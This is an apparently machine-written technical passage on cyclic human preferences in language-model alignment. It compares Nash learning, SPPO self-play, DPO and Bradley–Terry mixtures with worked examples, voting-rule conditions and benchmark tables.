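In the cycle of 90% preferences, a policy that always writes Thorough loses 90% of the time to one that always writes Warm. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins at least half the time on average against any policy. For example, against a policy that always writes Thorough, its Thorough responses win 50% of the time, its Brief responses 10% and its Warm responses 90%, an average of 50%.

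When the margins in a preference cycle are unequal, the responses get unequal shares of the mixture. For the group with three rankings, the solution is to write Warm 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. Warm gets the largest share because it beats Thorough and loses only narrowly to Brief, whereas Brief loses heavily to Thorough.

But each user sees one response, which is drawn from the mixture without regard to who the user is. The table shows how often a random member of this group would get the response they rank first or last.

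| Policy | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always Thorough | 40% | 20% |
| Nash mixture | 36% | 36% |
| Each person's own favourite | 100% | 0% |

Always writing Thorough gives people their favourite slightly more often than the mixture does, and their least favourite much less often. The argument for the mixture is stability. If the policy always writes Thorough, a competitor can win 60% of comparisons by always writing Warm, but no competitor can do that against the mixture. This matters to a developer who wants to win votes between chatbots, but it is less clear that an individual user wants it. With the mixture, a user who asks the same question twice could also get a different kind of answer for no reason they can see.

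Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses are exactly tied, a Nash policy gives a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The winner is then the only solution, even if other responses form a cycle below it. Without a Condorcet winner, the policy mixes at least three responses.

In the earlier example, 60% of annotators ranked Thorough over Brief over Warm, and 40% ranked Brief over Warm over Thorough. Bradley–Terry put Brief first. Nash learning would produce a model that always gives the Thorough response, even though 40% of annotators rank it last. Removing Warm from the dataset changed the Bradley–Terry result but would not affect the Nash learning result.

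This example weakens one advantage that Liu and colleagues see in Nash learning, its ability to preserve minority preferences. If a 51% majority prefers one response to each alternative, Nash learning removes all the alternatives. Minorities get their preferred response only when majority preferences form a cycle and no other response beats every response in it.

They also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses would cut it to about a tenth. Like their theorem on cycles, this result assumes a fixed number of annotators. In a large population whose rankings follow Luce's rule, the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner.

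### Finding the Nash policy by self-play

In practice, developers cannot list every possible response, so they have the policy compete with itself. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), one round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The preference model estimates each response's average probability of beating the others in the sample.
3. Training makes responses that win more than half the time more likely, and the rest less likely.

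With the 90% cycle, suppose the policy currently writes Thorough 60% of the time and Warm and Brief 20% each. Warm wins 66% of the time against this policy, Thorough 50% and Brief 34%, so the next round produces more Warm. Once Warm is common, Brief starts to win, and once Brief is common, Thorough does. The proof that such methods reach the Nash policy applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. The published experiments ran three rounds and evaluated the policy after each one. If the preferences were really cyclic, each of those policies could be at any point in the cycle.

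The experiments also give little sign that cyclic preferences improved the policies. Zhang and colleagues trained policies using either a Bradley–Terry model or their own model to judge each round. In all 12 comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the policies trained with their model beat GPT-4-Turbo more often than the Bradley–Terry policies did. But they also wrote longer responses, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

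The hybrid model did better. The table shows length-corrected win rates on the same benchmark after three rounds, starting from a policy that scored 33.1%.

| Preference model and method | 2-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% |

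With the larger judge, the hybrid model was no better than Bradley–Terry under the same training method. The best results came from a method that reweights the transitive and cyclic parts each round, multiplying the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round *t*. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third. Starting with the cyclic part instead gave 38.7% with the larger judge. These results suggest that giving the transitive part more weight helped, at least early in training.

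### DPO and Nash learning as voting rules

Even if people's cycles are real, Nash learning can respond to their votes in strange ways. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, treat each training method as a voting rule. It takes the reference model's probabilities and the annotators' rankings, and returns new probabilities. They check the rules against conditions that a good voting method might be expected to meet:

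| Condition | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability | holds | fails if the penalty for drift is weak |
| Adding a person who ranks a response first never lowers its probability | can fail | can fail |
| Two batches of rankings give the same result in either order | holds | can fail |

The first condition is called **monotonicity**, and a cycle shows how it fails. Suppose half of the 40% of annotators who rank Thorough over Brief over Warm originally put Brief first and Thorough second. Thorough then beats Brief, Brief beats Warm, and Warm beats Thorough, each 60% of the time, and the Nash mixture gives each response a probability of one third. When these annotators move Thorough up to first place, its probability falls from 33% to 20%. Brief becomes a worse choice because it loses to Thorough more often, and this benefits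 Warm, which beats Thorough. DPO would raise Thorough's probability in response to the same change.

A strong enough penalty for drifting from the reference model prevents this. With the penalty, the Nash policy satisfies

π(A) ∝ π_ref(A) × e^(margin of A / 2τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty, and the margin is how much more often A wins than loses against the policy's own responses. The formula resembles the one for RLHF, except that the margin changes as the policy does. Holliday and colleagues prove that monotonicity is guaranteed for complete rankings if and only if τ is at least 1/8. The original Nash learning experiments reported results for a τ of 0.008.

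Under DPO, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability, because the annotator also ranks the other responses, and this can help a rival response more. In one case from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people ranked four responses to each of 1,399 prompts, the probability fell from 87% to 27% after one such person was added.

Such reversals are uncommon across the whole dataset because one person seldom changes the result noticeably. Among prompts where one person could change a probability by at least one percentage point, Nash learning violated monotonicity in about 5% with τ = 0.01 and in none with τ = 0.1. DPO with β = 0.1 violated the condition on new annotators in 14–20% of such prompts.

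The order of training caused more problems. For at least 18–21% of all prompts, the annotators could be split into two batches so that the result of Nash learning depended on which batch came first. This matters to developers who train in stages. In one case, the policy ended up writing one response almost every time when trained in one order, and a different response when trained in the other.

The analysis treats the four responses as separate options, but training a language model on one response also affects similar ones. Holliday and colleagues therefore tested the theory by training real models. The DPO results closely matched it. The Nash learning results mostly did too, but sometimes the model failed to learn a response that annotators strongly favoured, because the reference model almost never wrote it.

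They also describe Borda-IPO, a variant of IPO that meets all the conditions in the table. It follows the Borda count, so, like DPO, it would treat an even cycle as indifference.

### Several rankings in place of one cycle

The group behind the uneven cycle contains nobody with circular preferences. A developer who knew the three rankings could describe the data fully without a cyclic term, by fitting a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses such a mixture. For each comparison, the model draws one of several orderings, and under ordering *k*

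P(A over B) = α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_A,k − θ_B,k)

Here θ is a response's score in that ordering and α is the share of answers given at random. Christiano and colleagues' correction for careless mistakes has the same form but uses a single ordering and fixes α at 10%.

A mixture of groups or moods, each with a consistent ranking, cannot explain every cycle. Under the limit that Regenwetter and colleagues tested, the three probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2, so if they are equal, none can exceed two thirds. The uneven cycle adds up to exactly 2, which the limit allows. The 90% cycle adds up to 2.7, so a mixture could not explain it if annotators' repeated answers really showed it.

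The study also estimated how many orderings it takes to describe each language model's choices. The estimate accounts for the orderings' unequal shares, so the three orderings in the human Moral Machine votes count as 2.6. On the moral dilemmas, the estimate was one for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is less certain because the statistical model allowed at most five orderings, and in tests on simulated data it recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five.

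To check for overfitting, the researchers held out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted the answers. The mixture improved predictions most on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. Half-lives have correct answers, so the improvement there probably reflects confusion like DeepSeek-R1's over the size of Denver.

The method applies to people more readily than the findings do. A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, and the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options. Human annotators remember their earlier answers and usually judge each pair only once. The study's one human dataset, the Moral Machine votes, pools many people, and the statistical model draws a new ordering for each vote without using the voter's identity. The three resulting orderings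 could therefore belong to three groups of people or to people who switch between points of view.

If different groups hold the different orderings, a developer could train a reward for each group and use a user's earlier choices to determine which one applies. Everyone in the example could then get their first choice. If each person instead switches between orderings, earlier choices are little help in predicting the next one, and the policy would have to infer the current ordering from the prompt or a clarifying question.
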